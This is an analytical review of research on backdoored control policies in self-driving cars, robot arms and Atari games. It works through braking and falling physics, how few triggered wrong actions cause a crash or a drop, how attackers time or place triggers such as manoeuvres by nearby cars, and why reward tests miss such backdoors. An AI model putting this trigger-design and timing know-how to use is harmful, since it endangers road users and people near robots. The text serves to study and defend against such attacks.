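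The comparison with coasting suits a trigger that appears while the car is cruising. If the car should already have been braking, the triggered action also delays the braking. An immediate stop from 20 m/s takes 25.0 metres, while a stop after one triggered step takes 26.4. One metre of the difference comes from the delay and 0.4 metres from the acceleration. With a half-second trigger, the delay accounts for 10 of the extra 14.3 metres. An attacker who only prevented the car from braking would therefore get most of the extra distance, with less conspicuous behaviour.

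Impact speed also varies a great deal between runs that each count as one collision. A car that still needs $x$ metres to stop when it reaches the obstacle hits it at $\sqrt{2bx}$. Suppose a car at 20 m/s has exactly enough room to coast for half a second and then brake to a stop. If it accelerates for that half second instead, it hits the obstacle at 8.3 m/s (30 km/h). If it has only enough room to coast for a single step before braking, and accelerates during that step, it hits at 2.5 m/s (9 km/h).

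The braking formula is older than any work on backdoored cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived it to work out how far one car must stay behind another. They assume that the rear car needs a response time before it reacts to danger, and that it may accelerate at up to a fixed limit in the meantime. Their rule also subtracts the distance that the front car covers while it brakes:

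$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho+\frac{a_{\max}\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, and $a_{\max}$ is the highest acceleration allowed during that time. The rear car brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and the front car at no more than $b_{\max}$. If the front car is stationary, $v_f$ is zero and the rule becomes the braking formula above.

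A car that keeps this distance, with a response time of at least 0.5 seconds and an acceleration allowance of at least 3 m/s², already has room for the triggered acceleration in the example. The calculation is the same whether the acceleration comes from an attacker or from an ordinary delay. The protection fails if the trigger lasts longer than the response time, or if the tampered policy doesn't brake afterwards. It also depends on who sets the numbers, a decision Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would leave to regulators.

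In moving traffic, the same triggered action uses up a larger share of the available gap. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², the front car's stopping distance of 25 metres is subtracted from both earlier figures. The rear car then needs a gap of 10.0 metres if it coasts for half a second and 14.3 metres if it accelerates. The extra 4.3 metres is 43% of the gap needed when coasting, compared with 12% in front of a wall.

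All these figures ignore steering, which can matter more than the trigger does. If the car can also accelerate sideways at 8 m/s², it moves two metres to the side in 0.7 seconds, ignoring the time it takes to turn the wheels. At 20 m/s, it travels 14 metres in that time but needs 25 metres to stop. A car 20 metres from a parked van may therefore be unable to stop but still able to swerve into an empty lane, so it isn't in an unavoidable-collision state. At 5 m/s, the car needs 3.5 metres to swerve but only 1.6 metres to stop.

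The braking calculation shows only whether the car can stop before it reaches the obstacle. A robot with a limited view of an unknown, changing environment may not be able to guarantee more than that. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* therefore guarantees only "passive motion safety", which means that the robot will be at rest if a collision takes place, though a pedestrian can still walk into it.

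### An object that falls

An object released from rest at height $h$ lands after $\sqrt{2h/g}$ seconds, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². From 0.3 metres above a table, this takes 0.25 seconds. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that run at 20 control steps per second and predict chunks of eight actions, so they observe the scene every 0.4 seconds. If the first action of a chunk opens the gripper at that height, the object lands before the policy's next observation. In 0.4 seconds an object can fall 0.78 metres, about the height of a table.

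If the release comes later in the chunk, the next image may arrive while the object is still falling, but this hardly helps. After 0.2 seconds, the object is 20 centimetres below the hand, moving at 2 m/s, and will land in less than 0.05 seconds. To catch it, the hand would have to overtake it and close around it within a single control step.

A release can therefore make a drop unavoidable after far fewer wrong steps than steering or acceleration would need to make a collision unavoidable. One step of acceleration at 3 m/s² moves the car less than half a centimetre further than coasting would and adds 0.15 m/s to its speed, which the brakes remove in 0.02 seconds. One step of free fall adds 0.49 m/s. Once the object has left the fingers, no command can slow it down, and gravity keeps adding speed after the triggered action has ended. A steering error lies between these cases because the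 car keeps drifting sideways until the policy corrects it. At 0.15 m/s, the car drifts 15 centimetres in a second, which is harmless in an empty lane but could be enough to hit a cyclist.

A single "open" command doesn't always release the object, however. The motor has to relax the grip before anything slips, and the next command may close the fingers again. Suppose the grip fails at time $r$ after the command begins, and the fingers then part and return at equal speed. A command of length $\tau$ leaves the object unsupported for $2(\tau-r)$ seconds, so it drops by

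$$\frac{g}{2}\big(2(\tau-r)\big)^2=2g(\tau-r)^2.$$

With $r=0.025$ seconds, a one-step command lets the object slip by 1.2 centimetres, about as far as the cup slipped in the sugar-bowl example. A two-step command lets it drop by 11 centimetres. If the fingers overlap the cup by three centimetres, they still hold it after one wrong step but drop it after two.

A slower gripper can prevent a drop or make one harder to stop. If the grip takes 0.06 seconds to fail, a one-step command, which lasts 0.05 seconds at 20 steps per second, is too short to release the object. But if the command lasts long enough to open the fingers wide, a slow gripper also takes longer to close again, and the object falls. The command's length depends partly on chunking and the control rate. Eight "open" actions in one chunk last 0.4 seconds at 20 steps per second. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which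 tests how robot-arm policies cope with changes to their hardware, also ran the control loop at 5 steps per second, where a single action lasts 0.2 seconds.

An attack success rate gives limited information about drops. In the DropVLA experiments, Zonghuan Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the gripper-opening action began within 0.05 seconds of the trigger. That is a strict test of how quickly the backdoor works, but a drop also depends on how long the gripper stays open and how high the object is.

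### Degrees of irreversibility

A wooden block that falls 30 centimetres onto a table is still a wooden block, and the arm may be able to pick it up. A wine glass that falls the same distance may be in pieces. Research on reinforcement learning offers a way to grade the difference. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action $a$ in state $s$, within $K$ steps, as

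$$\phi_K(s,a)=\sup_{\pi}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big(\text{the system returns to } s \text{ within } K \text{ steps}\ \big|\ s_t=s,\ a_t=a\big).$$

The symbol sup means the definition uses the best chance any policy could achieve. With no limit on the number of steps, an action is reversible if this chance is 1 and irreversible if it is 0. The chance is 0 for the broken glass and close to 1 for the block, provided the block stays within the arm's reach.

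They also define a version for one fixed policy, $\phi_{\pi,K}$, which is more useful after a triggered action. Suppose a skilled policy would pick the block up again within 60 steps in 95% of attempts, while the tampered policy, which was not trained on dropped blocks, would do so in 40%. The drop is then almost fully reversible for robots in general but mostly irreversible for this one. Reversibility also depends on how much time is left. Zonghuan Xu and colleagues allowed at most 220 steps per run in one LIBERO suite. If the block falls at step 200, only 20 steps remain and the task fails, whereas the same drop earlier in the run would have delayed the task by only a few seconds.

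In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) ask whether a robot can get back to the kind of state in which it normally starts, since most tasks don't require returning to exactly the same state. They train a second policy to reset the scene and estimate its chance of success before each action. If that chance is too low, the reset policy takes over before the robot acts. In practice, they call a state irreversible once the reset policy has failed a set number of times, and a person then has to step in. They acknowledge that this test can't prove irreversibility, because a poor reset policy also fails in states from which a better one would recover.

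Outcomes that only a person can undo form a useful grade between the block and the glass. If a block rolls off the table, the arm can't retrieve it, but anyone in the room can put it back. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) shows how much this depends on the arm's surroundings. In one simulated experiment, a robot arm without a backdoor learned to move objects around a table while nobody reset the scene. As the goals moved closer to the table's edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. With a shelf added just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table as often as before, but none were permanently lost.

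Another simulated state was unrecoverable even before anything had fallen. A cube started near the edge of the table, already sliding outward, and the arm couldn't reach around to block it. In the hardest version reported, the cube was lost in 95.4% of runs, whether the robot had no safety system, a learned one, or an idealised one that used the simulator's record of which states were recoverable. A learned detector predicted the falls almost perfectly, but its warnings didn't help because no available action could stop the cube.

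Whether an action can be undone doesn't determine whether it does harm. If a robot arm sets down a cup, lets go and then folds away, the action is hard to undo, but it completes the task. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that an irreversible outcome can be a good one. A car that hits a pedestrian's leg at walking pace can back up to exactly where it was, so a measure that tracks only the car's position would count the action as fully reversible.

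## Experiments on timing: how few wrong steps cause failure

In the video game Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away, but it loses the point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* by slightly altering single images seen by a trained player. Altering the image at step 25 did not affect the score, but altering it at step 84 sent the paddle down instead of up, and it missed the ball. At step 84 the player was in a critical state, where the choice of a single action greatly changes the outcome and V − Q is large for at least one available action. The average damage from a triggered action therefore depends on how common critical states are and on whether the trigger tends to appear in them.

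The earliest of these experiments used adversarial inputs, not backdoors. The attacker could pick a different wrong action each time, whereas a backdoor usually triggers one fixed action, so the step counts below are closer to a best case for the attacker.

### Finding the worst moment

Previous attacks had altered every image. Lin and colleagues wanted to alter as few as possible, so they needed a way to recognise a critical state while the game was running. They used the policy's own confidence. If $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, they compute

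$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(s,a)-\min_a \pi(s,a)$$

and attack only when $c(s)$ reaches a threshold. A policy that strongly prefers one action probably has a reason to. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

Confidence turns out to be an unreliable guide. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a forecast instead. They trained a model to predict the next state from the current state and action. From step $t$, the model predicts where the system will be $M$ steps later if the policy acts normally. It then repeats the prediction with wrong actions in the first $N$ steps and the policy's own actions after that. Their measure of damage is the gap between the two predicted futures,

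$$DAM=\left|T(s'_{t+M})-T(s_{t+M})\right|,$$

where $s'$ is the future with the wrong actions and $T$ is a number, chosen separately for each task, that expresses how bad a state is. The attacker acts only if the gap exceeds a threshold. In effect this is a state deviation measured along one dimension, used as a cheap substitute for V − Q. (They also tried predicted reward, but it became inaccurate over longer forecasts.) It is a crude substitute. Because of the absolute value, a wrong action that happened to bring a car back from the edge of the road to the middle would also count as damage.

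In the driving game TORCS, $T$ was the car's distance from the centre of the track. Sun and colleagues set $N=1$ and $M=3$, so the forecast included two steps in which the policy could start to correct the error. They tried 200 steering angles at every step. A single wrong steering command at a well-chosen moment usually ended in a collision or loss of control. They replayed the attacks in the simulator and found that the forecast had identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

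They also ran Lin's method on TORCS, using a policy with only seven steering settings. The method needed about 80 wrong steps, a fifth of the run, to do comparable damage. The forecast tended to place attacks near a corner, where the car was already unstable. The confidence measure tended to place them on a straight. The policy strongly preferred one action there because it could earn a lot of reward, but a wrong action did little harm.

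In the Atari games Pong and Breakout, two wrong steps were enough to make the paddle miss the ball. Sun and colleagues compare this with Lin's 25%, but Lin's figure is for ruining the score of a whole game, and a game of Pong contains many points. When they reran Lin's method with their own, smaller goal, it needed six steps in Pong and five in Breakout, or 9.0% and 4.5% of the steps. Forecasting still reduced the number of wrong steps needed by a factor of about three, which is much less than the comparison with 25% implies.

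In a second method from the same study, a separate policy learns by trial and error when to interfere. Its reward is whatever the victim loses, so the method needs no hand-made measure of damage. In the physics simulator MuJoCo, the policy needed one wrong step to significantly reduce the victim's reward for Hopper (a one-legged robot), two for a balancing pole, three for the two-legged Walker2d and five for the running robot HalfCheetah. The paper's abstract gives the number as "fewer than 5", but HalfCheetah took five. Sun and colleagues put each step at about 4 milliseconds, so five steps last about 0.02 seconds, less than half of one control step on a typical robot arm.

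Making a policy fail is much easier than making it do something specific. In another of Lin's experiments, the attacker altered the image at every step to lead the player to a chosen state. When that state was less than 40 steps ahead, the attack worked more than 70% of the time in only three of the five games.

### An opponent that learns when to trigger

The clearest experiment on choosing when to trigger a backdoor comes from games. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) studied players with a backdoor that an opponent can activate by standing still for four steps. In Boxing, for example, the backdoored player then also stands still for four steps. A separate network learns when the opponent should use the trigger. Its reward is the opponent's reward minus a penalty for each use, which encourages saving the trigger for good moments.

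In Boxing, one backdoored player averaged 82.6 points when the opponent never used the trigger. The average fell to 75.1 when the opponent spent 5% of its steps on the trigger, 67.9 at 10%, 30.7 at 20% and 13.1 at 30%, so most of the loss came between 10% and 20%. In Pong, a similar player's score fell from 14.1 to 9.2 at 5%, but only to 7.5 at 10%. The Pong result is roughly what we would expect if a few critical moments decided the match, because the first few triggers would then do most of the damage. Boxing may have fewer decisive moments, in which case an attacker would have to win through many small gains.

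The pauses alone didn't cause the damage. A Pong player without a backdoor scored 18.9 against an opponent that never paused in this way and 19.4 against one that paused on 30% of its steps. But Liu and colleagues didn't measure scores with the same number of triggers at random moments, so their results don't show how much of the damage came from good timing.

In one failed experiment, they let a network choose when to use the trigger during the victim's training, hoping to plant the backdoor more efficiently. The network easily found moments when the victim could perform the backdoor action without hurting its score, even in Pong, which has obvious critical moments. The backdoor seemed to work during training, but in later Pong tests the victim responded to only 12% to 26% of triggers.

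Making the wrong behaviour last longer increased the damage in one test and reduced it in another. In Surround, another two-player game, Liu and colleagues doubled the victim's response from four steps to eight. When the trigger took up 10% of steps, the longer response did less damage than the shorter one (a score of 6.4 against 4.5). At 30%, it did more damage (−2.2 against 0.7). They explain that a longer response is more harmful when it occurs but harder for the victim to learn, so it occurs less often.

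### Five, ten or twenty steps

The most direct tests of duration come from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded runs without practising. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, planted backdoors by altering 10% of the recordings for three simulated walking robots and a lane-keeping car. They then showed the trigger either once, for 5, 10 or 20 consecutive steps from a random starting step, or for a single step at regular intervals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UBA-ORL*, reused this protocol for a backdoor that stays largely dormant until the policy's owner deletes certain training data. The table gives the average loss of reward in both studies, measured after the deletion in *UBA-ORL*.

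| Task | 5 steps in a row | 10 in a row | 20 in a row | Every 50th step | Every 10th step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Gong and colleagues | 44% | 48% | 63% | 28% | 46% |
| Half-Cheetah, Gong and colleagues | 11% | 31% | 54% | 13% | 36% |
| Walker2D, Gong and colleagues | 26% | 38% | 65% | 15% | 60% |
| Lane-keeping car, Gong and colleagues | 22% | 26% | 47% | 5% | 20% |
| Hopper, Wang and colleagues | 19% | 37% | 46% | 36% | 79% |
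| Walker2D, Wang and colleagues | 27% | 30% | 36% | 44% | 73% |

The two studies scale their losses differently. In Gong, a 100% loss means a score as low as that of a policy trained to do as badly as possible, while in Wang it means a score of zero.

A full robot run lasts 1,000 steps, so a trigger at every 50th step gives 20 triggered steps, as many as one trigger lasting 20 steps. In Gong's experiments, the 20 consecutive steps did two to four times as much damage as the 20 spaced ones. The car's runs averaged about 200 steps, so its matching column is every 10th step, and the result is similar (47% against 20%). This fits the theory, since a robot's policy has 49 steps to get back on course after each isolated wrong step.

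Neither study tested a single triggered step, but the results for triggered steps spaced far apart allow a rough estimate. One Half-Cheetah policy, which had learned by plain imitation, scored 4,174 without the trigger and 3,729 with a trigger at every 50th step. If the 20 triggered steps acted independently, each lowered the score by about 22 points, as much as the robot normally earns in five steps. So on average the policy seems to have recovered fairly quickly from an isolated wrong action. Twenty consecutive triggered steps lowered the same policy's score to 2,296, a loss of about 94 points per step.

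Most of that loss must have come after the trigger had gone, because twenty steps are only 2% of a run and the policy lost 45% of its score. A Half-Cheetah run doesn't end when the robot falls over, so the policy had time to recover but often did not.

Wang's results don't reproduce the advantage of consecutive steps. On average, a trigger on 20 consecutive steps did more damage than one on every 50th step in Hopper, but less in Walker2D. The effect also varied widely between policies. A trigger on every 50th step reduced one Walker2D policy's reward by 2% and another's by 65%.

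Part of the disagreement may come from when the trigger starts. Wang and colleagues choose the starting step at random from the whole planned length of the run. On average, the robot has already earned half of its reward by then, so even a trigger that always ended the run immediately would reduce the total by only about 50%. Relative to that limit, 20 triggered steps on Hopper eliminated about nine tenths of the reward the robot had yet to earn, and five steps eliminated nearly two fifths. Repeated triggers begin early in every run, so this limit does not apply to them. Some of Gong's losses for a single 20-step trigger are above 50%, so those triggers probably started earlier on average.

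The losses also depend on how well the policy learned the backdoor. For one learning algorithm on Hopper, Gong and colleagues report a loss of 86% from a ten-step trigger. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt that attack with a different trigger pattern, the loss was 0%. The robot's physics was the same in both tests, so a small loss in these tables may mean either that the policy recovered from wrong actions or that the trigger never caused any.

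### Random faults and chosen faults

Driving software provides a sharper contrast between random and chosen timing, although the evidence concerns computer faults and not attacks. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu in simulators. They define the safety margin as

$$\delta=d_{\text{safe}}-d_{\text{stop}},$$

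the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if the margin is positive without it and zero or negative with it. As in Sun's method, a model predicts both futures and compares them.

In three scenarios with Baidu's software, the guided search covered 41 kinds of fault, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle, at each of 7,200 camera frames. It identified 561 faults as critical in under four hours. When Jha and colleagues simulated these one at a time, 460 caused hazards, all in 68 of the 7,200 frames. About 5,000 random injections, run over several weeks, caused no hazards.

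"Hazard" covers both coming within one metre of an obstacle and leaving the lane. The median closest distance in the guided runs was 0.32 metres, so the 460 hazards seem to include near misses.

Timing doesn't explain the whole contrast, because the guided search also used more harmful faults. It chose from 295,200 combinations of fault and frame. If the 5,000 random injections had come evenly from the same list, about eight of them should have been hazardous. But many of the random injections were much milder. In 2,400 of them, the researchers flipped bits in the graphics processor, and only 1.9% of those faults changed a driving command at all.

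The 68 critical frames, or 0.9% of the total, are the more useful figure for timing alone. Jha and colleagues found no critical frames in a scenario with no other vehicle in the car's lane. In the other two scenarios, 0.88% and 1.96% of frames were critical. The critical frames came when the software first registered a pedestrian, when the car began to brake, and around turns. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the researchers did not simulate every fault that the model excluded.

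Longer faults were dangerous at more moments, but timing still mattered. In one run, NVIDIA's system sped up during 30 consecutive frames of corrupted throttle commands and then braked enough to compensate. In a run with Baidu's system, a fault of the same length began too late for the car to stop.

### Triggers met by chance and triggers placed on purpose

Suppose that a backdoor makes a car take the most harmful action available for one frame, and that the trigger appears at a random moment in driving like that in Jha's three scenarios. Each appearance then has about a 0.9% chance of causing a hazard, and the chance of at least one hazard in 100 independent appearances is 61%. A real backdoor with one fixed action would cause hazards less often, because full throttle would not cause a crash in a scene where only a swerve would. Even so, a low risk per appearance adds up across a fleet of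 cars that share a backdoored model.

A longer trigger is more likely to overlap a critical frame, but how much more likely depends on whether those frames are clustered. In the scenario with the most critical frames (47 of 2,400), a 20-frame trigger with a random start would overlap at least one of them about 3% of the time if all 47 were adjacent, and about 39% of the time if they were evenly spread. Braking and turning take many frames, so a figure closer to 3% seems more realistic.

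An attacker can avoid these odds without reacting in real time by choosing where to place the trigger. Sun's attacker needed a forecast at every step, but a bend in a road doesn't move, so an attacker can put a mark beside it in advance. The chance of a bad outcome then depends mainly on how reliably the backdoor responds to the mark and whether its one action is harmful at that spot.

Chance encounters with the trigger aren't evenly spread over time either. If the trigger is a mug, a robot arm may see it best when reaching for something beside it, when a small error is most likely to knock something over. A large road sign could instead set off the backdoor from far away on a straight road, leaving the car time to recover. The trigger can also be the dangerous situation itself, such as a certain speed at a certain distance from the car ahead, so it can't appear at a harmless moment.

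## Driving simulations: triggers set by speed and distance

Some backdoors make a car misbehave when it is travelling at a certain speed and a certain distance behind a slower car. The rest of the time, the car drives normally. Somebody usually has to drive the slower car to set off the backdoor, but the wrong action then happens when the situation is already dangerous.

In simulators, several of these backdoors caused a crash in nearly every triggered run, on average within five seconds. The first wrong action's share of the damage is less clear, but for the simplest case, the published speeds and distances allow a rough estimate.

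### Speeding up instead of braking

In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in a simulated car that was supposed to prevent traffic jams. The car shared a 230-metre, single-lane ring road with 20 others that behaved like human drivers, who bunch up into waves of stopping and starting. A policy trained by reinforcement learning chose the car's acceleration based on the speeds and positions of that car and the one ahead. Without a backdoor, the policy smoothed out the traffic in about 50 seconds, and the cars then moved at 3.8 m/s (14 km/h), about five metres apart.

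The trigger was a combination of about 4 m/s for the car's own speed, 2 m/s for the car ahead and 2.4 metres for the gap between them. The backdoored policy had learned to accelerate in this situation, where a sensible driver would brake. Wang and colleagues call this an insurance attack, because the driver in front slows down on purpose so that the car behind hits them and its driver has to pay.

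In one run, the backdoored car was travelling at 3.99 m/s, 2.17 metres behind a car that had slowed to 2.23 m/s. The backdoored car accelerated at 0.78 m/s² and hit the car ahead a second later. In the same situation, the policy without the backdoor braked at 2.98 m/s² and avoided the crash. The backdoored car crashed in all 20 simulations with different starting traffic.

When no attacker slowed down, the backdoored policy earned an average reward of 468.2, 0.2% less than the clean policy's 469.2. The largest loss in any of the experiments was 1%. But the reward measures only how steadily the traffic moves and how close it stays to the desired speed, with no penalty for collisions or narrow gaps. Also, once the policy has spaced the cars five metres apart, a two-metre gap should hardly ever arise. The test could therefore reveal very little about this backdoor. Ordinary test driving might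 reveal more, since cars on real roads close in on slower ones in every queue.

### How long the wrong action has to last

The car crashed because it did not brake. When the backdoor was triggered, the car was closing on the car ahead at 1.76 m/s and would have hit it after 1.23 seconds even if it had coasted. Accelerating brought the crash forward by less than a quarter of a second and raised the impact speed from about 1.8 to 2.5 m/s.

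In the two-lane experiment, the policy had learned to accelerate at about 0.69 m/s², but in the reported run it accelerated at only 0.09 m/s², presumably because the speeds and the gap differed from those in the training examples. Measured against the attacker's chosen action, the backdoor mostly failed. The car still crashed after about a second, but it would have crashed only 0.02 seconds later if it had coasted.

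The formula for a car that accelerates before it brakes also applies when the car follows a leader at constant speed, with the closing speed in place of the car's own speed. In the single-lane run, braking immediately at the clean policy's 2.98 m/s² would use 0.52 of the 2.17 metres. Accelerating for a tenth of a second before braking at the same rate would use 0.75 metres. The car could have accelerated for up to 0.65 seconds and still avoided the crash, so one wrong control step was far from enough to cause it.

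The two-lane run left less room. The clean policy braked at only 0.98 m/s², which would have used 2.02 of the available 2.08 metres. If it never braked harder, one wrong 0.05-second step would have caused a collision. But a policy can usually brake harder as the gap shrinks, and the attacker's car held its low speed for only one second.

### A trigger that keeps itself switched on

If the backdoored car needed more than half a second of wrong actions to crash, something had to keep them coming. Wang and colleagues explain what. They chose the triggered acceleration so that

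$$v_{\text{car}}\tau+a\tau^2-(\text{gap}+v_{\text{lead}}\tau)>\epsilon,$$

with $\tau$ set to one second and $\epsilon$ to five centimetres. Roughly, this means that if the car accelerates for one second, it will reach the leader. They point out that once the condition is true, it stays true until the crash, because the gap only shrinks.

In the single-lane run, the left-hand side of the trigger condition starts at 0.37 metres. After a tenth of a second of acceleration, it has grown to 0.63 metres because the car is faster and the gap is smaller. The first wrong action has moved the car further into the trigger condition, which produces the second wrong action, and so on. A sticker that a robot arm uncovers for one control step doesn't create this feedback. The feedback also depends on which action the attacker chooses. In a companion attack on traffic flow, the triggered action was braking,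 which tends to take the car out of the speed range that triggered it.

This makes V − Q awkward to apply. V − Q assumes that the policy returns to normal after one triggered action, in which case the first action in this run would do almost no harm. But if the backdoor stays active, that action helps bring about all the later ones, and the combined result is a crash.

The remark about the gap applies to the inequality, which a neural network doesn't necessarily follow exactly. The policy learned from examples clustered around one combination of speeds and distance, so it might have gone back to braking at a gap of half a metre. The crash is evidence that it didn't do so in time, because the car would have avoided hitting the car ahead if it had resumed normal braking within the first 0.65 seconds.

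From the same starting point, braking at 2.98 m/s² instead makes the condition false after about 0.2 seconds. If the backdoor follows the inequality even approximately, anything that forced the car to brake for that long would also switch off the trigger.

### Which traffic leads to the trigger

An attacker in the car ahead still has to create the combination of speeds and distance that activates the trigger. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, examined which traffic states make this possible. They worked backwards, as in the calculation of unavoidable collisions, but started from the trigger condition instead of the crash and considered the lead car's commands.

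They count a state as a trigger state if accelerating at $a$ for a time $t$ would close the gap:

$$v_{\text{lead}}\,t+\text{gap}\le v_{\text{car}}\,t+a\,t^2.$$

Take a car at 15 m/s behind another at 10 m/s, with $t=1$ second and $a=3$ m/s². The left side is 10 metres plus the gap and the right side is 18 metres, so every gap up to 8 metres passes the test. That is slightly too generous. Under constant acceleration, a car gains $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, so only gaps up to 6.5 metres would actually close within the second. (The term $at^2$ would be right if the car gained all its extra speed at the start.)

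The missing half makes little difference if the car keeps accelerating, because from 8 metres it hits the leader after 1.18 seconds instead of 1. If it stops accelerating after one second, it is gaining on the leader at 8 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs another 4 metres to match the leader's speed, but it has at most 1.5. Any gap below 10.5 metres leads to a crash if the policy accelerates for a full second before it brakes, so the test is too narrow in this respect.

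The result is very different if the wrong action lasts for only one step of 0.05 seconds. To avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, the car needs a gap of 1.56 metres if it brakes immediately and 1.91 metres if it accelerates for one step first. A single wrong step therefore decides the outcome only at gaps between 1.56 and 1.91 metres, although gaps up to 8 metres can pass the test. At smaller gaps the car crashes even if it brakes immediately, and at larger ones it can still slow down in time after the wrong step.

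Li and colleagues ran their experiments on the same kind of ring road with a much milder acceleration of 0.5 m/s², which reduces the discrepancy in the formula to 25 centimetres. They picked 1,000 random states from the regions they had calculated and let the lead car follow the calculated commands. The traffic reached the trigger condition in over 99% of cases. This figure measures how often the attacker could activate the trigger from states already selected as suitable, not how often cars crashed or how often ordinary traffic is in such a state.

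In the run shown in detail, the attacker manipulated the lead car for 0.5 seconds. This is the time the attacker needed, not the duration of the backdoored car's wrong action. By the end of it, the backdoored car was doing about 4 m/s, the lead car about 2 m/s, and the gap was about 2.2 metres. The backdoored policy did not brake during the next second or so, and the cars collided.

Some of the dangerous states occur well before the crash. One attack took ten seconds to reach the trigger, and the lead car only had to slow down at 0.07 m/s² for a while and then hold its speed, which few people would notice. As a defence, Li and colleagues suggest training policies to avoid every state from which a hostile lead car could bring about the trigger. In practice, that would mostly mean keeping a longer distance from the car ahead.

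### Manoeuvres as triggers

A trigger can also be a sequence of movements by other cars. In *Don't Watch Me*, Yu and Liu (2022) used one nearby car. In one trigger, it pulls in front of the backdoored car at 25 m/s, then returns to its original lane while slowing to 20 m/s. In simulation, they tested two such triggers on a highway, one on a two-way road, and one at a roundabout.

| Simulation | Usual speed of the backdoored car | Triggered runs with a crash | Time from trigger to crash |
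|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road, Wang and colleagues | 4 m/s | 20 of 20 | 1 s in one run |
| Ring road, Li and colleagues | 4 m/s | no figure | about 1 s in one run |
| Highway, first trigger, Yu and Liu | 30 m/s | 100% | 2.6 s on average |
| Highway, second trigger, Yu and Liu | 30 m/s | 100% | 2.3 s on average |
| Two-way road, Yu and Liu | 12 m/s | 100% | 4.4 s on average |
| Roundabout, Yu and Liu | 11 m/s | 98.5% | 1.8 s on average |

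These times show how long the backdoor took to cause a crash, which may be much longer than the wrong behaviour had to last to make one inevitable. In the ring-road run, the crash took 1 second, but 0.65 seconds of wrong behaviour was enough to make it inevitable. Yu and Liu counted a success if the car crashed within a set period after the trigger, and during training they rewarded the policy throughout that period for getting close to the car in front and for crashing. The backdoored policy therefore adjusts its actions instead of outputting a fixed one. It uses feedback, which normally helps correct errors, to steer, accelerate or change lanes as needed until it hits something, and it has several seconds to try other actions if the first doesn't work.

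This trigger ends before the crash, so the policy must remember it. When Yu and Liu planted the same backdoors in a network without memory, the crash rate fell to between 0% and 5% on the highway and the two-way road. At the roundabout it was 31%, but that network crashed in 36% of roundabout runs with no trigger, so the backdoor probably didn't cause all of those crashes. Even their best policy crashed in 24% of untriggered roundabout runs, and in 20% when it had no backdoor, which makes it a poor test of how well a competent policy would recover.

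Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, used the coordinated paths of two cars as the trigger. In one version, both cars pass the backdoored car at the same time, one on each side, and the backdoored car then suddenly turns left or brakes. The attackers stay clear of the collision, unlike the driver in the insurance attack. The danger comes mainly from the action, because swerving left at speed is hazardous on almost any road, while being passed by two cars at once is fairly harmless.

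In Chen and colleagues' main tests, between 53% and 100% of triggered runs failed, depending on the manoeuvre, the action and the difficulty of the map. A run failed if the car didn't reach its destination, whether or not it crashed. On the two harder maps, a policy without a backdoor also failed in about a fifth of runs. Chen and colleagues describe cars that turned left and hit the roadside, but they don't say how long after the trigger the crashes happened.

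The durations they do give, ten seconds for two cars passing and three seconds for a car braking ahead, are time windows from a separate search. They searched recordings of real American traffic for manoeuvres that resembled their triggers. Two cars passing in step made up 0.13% of passing events, about one in 770, so a large fleet would still meet the trigger by chance.

The learned trigger was also much broader than the intended one. Before extra training, a single passing car was enough to set off the backdoor, and 78% to 100% of runs with such partial matches failed. Extra training on similar but harmless manoeuvres cut this to 13% or less, but it didn't work for speed. A trigger learned from cars passing at 60 mph also worked at anything from 25 to 80 mph. An attacker may therefore be unable to use this method to restrict the wrong action to the most dangerous speed.

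In one defence test, Chen and colleagues smoothed the actions in the training data by averaging over three steps. This cuts an isolated one-step command to a third but barely changes a long run of identical commands. Failures from sudden braking fell from 100% to between 21% and 31%, while failures from the left turn stayed at 100%. They attribute the difference to the more complicated coordination that turning requires. Another possible reason is that the left turn lasted longer.

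### Missing sensors and missing brakes

The ring-road crashes are believable because the physics is simple. A car gaining on the one ahead at walking pace will hit it if nobody brakes. The simulated outcome of a swerve at 30 m/s is harder to believe, because a real swerve depends on tyres, road surface and body roll, which the highway simulator represents crudely or not at all.

A bigger doubt is whether the backdoor would detect its trigger in a real car. The ring-road policies received speeds and positions directly from the simulator, whereas a real car has to estimate them from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). In the single-lane run, an error of 0.4 m/s in the estimated closing speed would have made the trigger condition look false at first, although the shrinking gap would soon have offset the error. Chen and colleagues tested a crude version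 of this problem by deleting 5% of the simulated lidar readings to imitate fog. With their main learning algorithm, the share of triggered runs that failed fell from 100% to 89%, so at least that backdoor doesn't depend on perfect data.

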